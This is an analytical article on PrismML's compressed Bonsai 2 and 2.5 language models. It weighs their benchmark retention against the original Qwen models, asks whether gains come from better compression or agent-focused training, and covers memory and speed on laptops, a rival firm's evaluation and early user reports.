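Bonsai 2.5 keeps 90% of the original model's average score on the three software engineering tests, up from 63% for Bonsai 2, and 99% on the five tool-use tests, up from 86%. Its Terminal-Bench score is still more than 10 points below the original's.

Bonsai 2.5 does better than Unsloth's version overall, especially on software engineering, where it averages 54.2 to Unsloth's 47.8. Its size advantage depends on the file. The 5.9 GB version uses PTQ1_0, a tightly packed format that needed PrismML's own copy of llama.cpp at launch. The file for standard llama.cpp is 7.67 GB, slightly larger than Unsloth's. For users with a few more gigabytes, a 10.1 GB version made with a method called GSQ-RCO matches Bonsai 2.5 on DeepSWE and beats it by 6 points on Terminal-Bench.

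### Better compression, or training for agent tasks

The improvement could mean that PrismML had learned to preserve more of Qwen3.8, or that it had trained the model specifically for agent work. If that training would have helped the 16-bit model just as much, comparing Bonsai 2.5 with the original 16-bit model, which never received it, understates how much performance the model loses in the ternary format.

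Targeted training seems to explain the gains in Bonsai 2.5. In July, PrismML acknowledged that long coding tasks were "not yet a strong target" and promised a version tuned for them. The gains are also concentrated where such training would help. The AppWorld score rose by 39 points and the SWE-bench score by 15, while the LiveCodeBench score fell by 0.8. Better compression might have raised scores more evenly, although Bonsai 2 was already so close to the original model on many short tests that it had little left to gain.

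Other results suggest that the training mainly restored abilities the original already had. Bonsai 2.5 beats Qwen3.8 on only three of the eight tests in the table, by at most 1.4 points, which could be chance. Unsloth's version kept most of the original's AppWorld score at 2.27 bits per weight, so low precision alone doesn't have to destroy this ability. Bonsai 2 has fewer bits per weight, but something in PrismML's conversion may have done additional damage. For example, if PrismML had retrained the September model mostly on short questions and answers, the model could have lost behaviors it needed for long tasks.

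The most useful test would be to give the 16-bit Qwen3.8 the same extra training and compare it with Bonsai 2.5. If Qwen3.8's SWE-bench score stayed near 80.6, the training would have repaired damage from the conversion without teaching much that was new. If the score rose to 88, Bonsai 2.5 would be 12 points behind instead of 5, and much of Bonsai 2.5's improvement would come from the agent training. PrismML could also train Bonsai 2 on ordinary text for just as long, to check whether the content of the training mattered or only the amount.

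Even these experiments might not cleanly separate repair from new agent training. PrismML could have used distillation on records of Qwen3.8 completing agent tasks, which would make the agent training part of the compression. The scores fit this explanation well, since a model that imitates its original should approach the original's score without going far beyond it. Repair therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain, but the published scores can't rule out a large contribution from new agent training.

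### Memory and time on long tasks

An agent also needs enough memory for a long record of its work. Only 16 of the 64 layers in July's 27B models keep a KV cache that grows with the text, while the others keep a running summary of fixed size. The cache therefore grows by about 66 KB per token at 16 bits, compared with 147 KB for April's 8B model.

PrismML measured the July model's peak memory at 8.4 GB with 4,000 tokens of text and 14.7 GB with 100,000. Compressing the cache to 4 bits lowers the peak at 100,000 tokens to 10.1 GB. With that compression, the full context of 262,000 tokens takes 12.8 GB, which fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory if little else is running.

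Time is a bigger constraint on ordinary hardware. With the July model, an M4 Pro processes a prompt at 125 tokens per second, so a 100,000-token collection of files would take more than 13 minutes. An M5 Max processes 830 tokens per second and would need about two minutes. Agent software can usually keep the cache between steps, so only new text has to be processed after the first reading. The model generates text at 18 tokens per second on the M4 Pro and 44 on the M5 Max.

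### What others have found

Syzygy Research, which sells a rival compressed model called Mach-1 Small, reported that Ternary Bonsai 27B kept an average of 93.6% of the original model's score over 12 benchmarks. PrismML's own results on the same benchmarks give 95.0%. Because Syzygy had an incentive to report a low figure for a competitor, its similar result is fairly good support for PrismML's July claim.

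The individual results differ more. Syzygy reports larger losses than PrismML on instruction following (78% retention versus 86% on IFBench, and 90% versus 96% on IFEval) but smaller losses on τ²-Bench and function calling. These differences suggest that Syzygy ran its own tests instead of copying PrismML's scores. None of the 12 benchmarks involves long software projects, so they don't test for the weakness that appeared in Bonsai 2.

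Syzygy reports 95.0% retention for Mach-1 Small, slightly more than for Bonsai. Retention compares each model only with its own original, and the two come from different Qwen3.6 models, so the higher figure doesn't show that Mach-1 Small is the better model.

A more direct comparison with the original model, Qwen3.6, is less favourable. *Bonsai-27B for hipfire (.hfq)*, the page for a version that runs on AMD graphics chips, reports a divergence of 0.536 for the July ternary model and 0.629 for the 1-bit one. Divergence, the measure of mismatch used in distillation, is zero when two models give the same probabilities. A value of 0.536 means that the ternary model typically gives the tokens Qwen3.6 favours about 59% of the probability that Qwen3.6 gives them. The ternary model can still score well on benchmarks, because it can reach the right answer in different words, but a divergence this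 large makes it hard to call the model a near copy of Qwen3.6.

Early users of Bonsai 2 reported problems that are surprising given the 98.2% figure. Cornelißen describes a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News in which one person said the browser version immediately got stuck in a loop and reasoned incorrectly. Another objected that the benchmarks left out long agent runs, and the November scores later showed that this was a serious omission. The developer Simon Willison waited more than 18 minutes for his usual test, a simple drawing written as code. The same drawing took another user 38 minutes on an older Mac at 14.2 tokens per second. That is more than 30,000 tokens, so the length of the output was as much of a problem as the speed.

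Reports on Bonsai 2.5 are more favourable but still mixed. One user said it built a working copy of Tetris without help on a Mac Mini with 24 GB of memory. Another asked for a simple loan calculator, and the model reached its output limit without producing anything usable. These are single attempts with different software and settings, so they don't show how often the model succeeds.

The most systematic of these reports comes from a user with a private set of eight long agent tasks. Bonsai 2.5 solved five, the same number as Bonsai 2, but took 17% fewer steps and 29% less time. These reductions are consistent with PrismML's claim that the new version works more efficiently. The equal number of successes is weak evidence against PrismML's higher scores, because an improvement like the one on SWE-bench, from 61% to 76%, would add only about one success in eight tasks.
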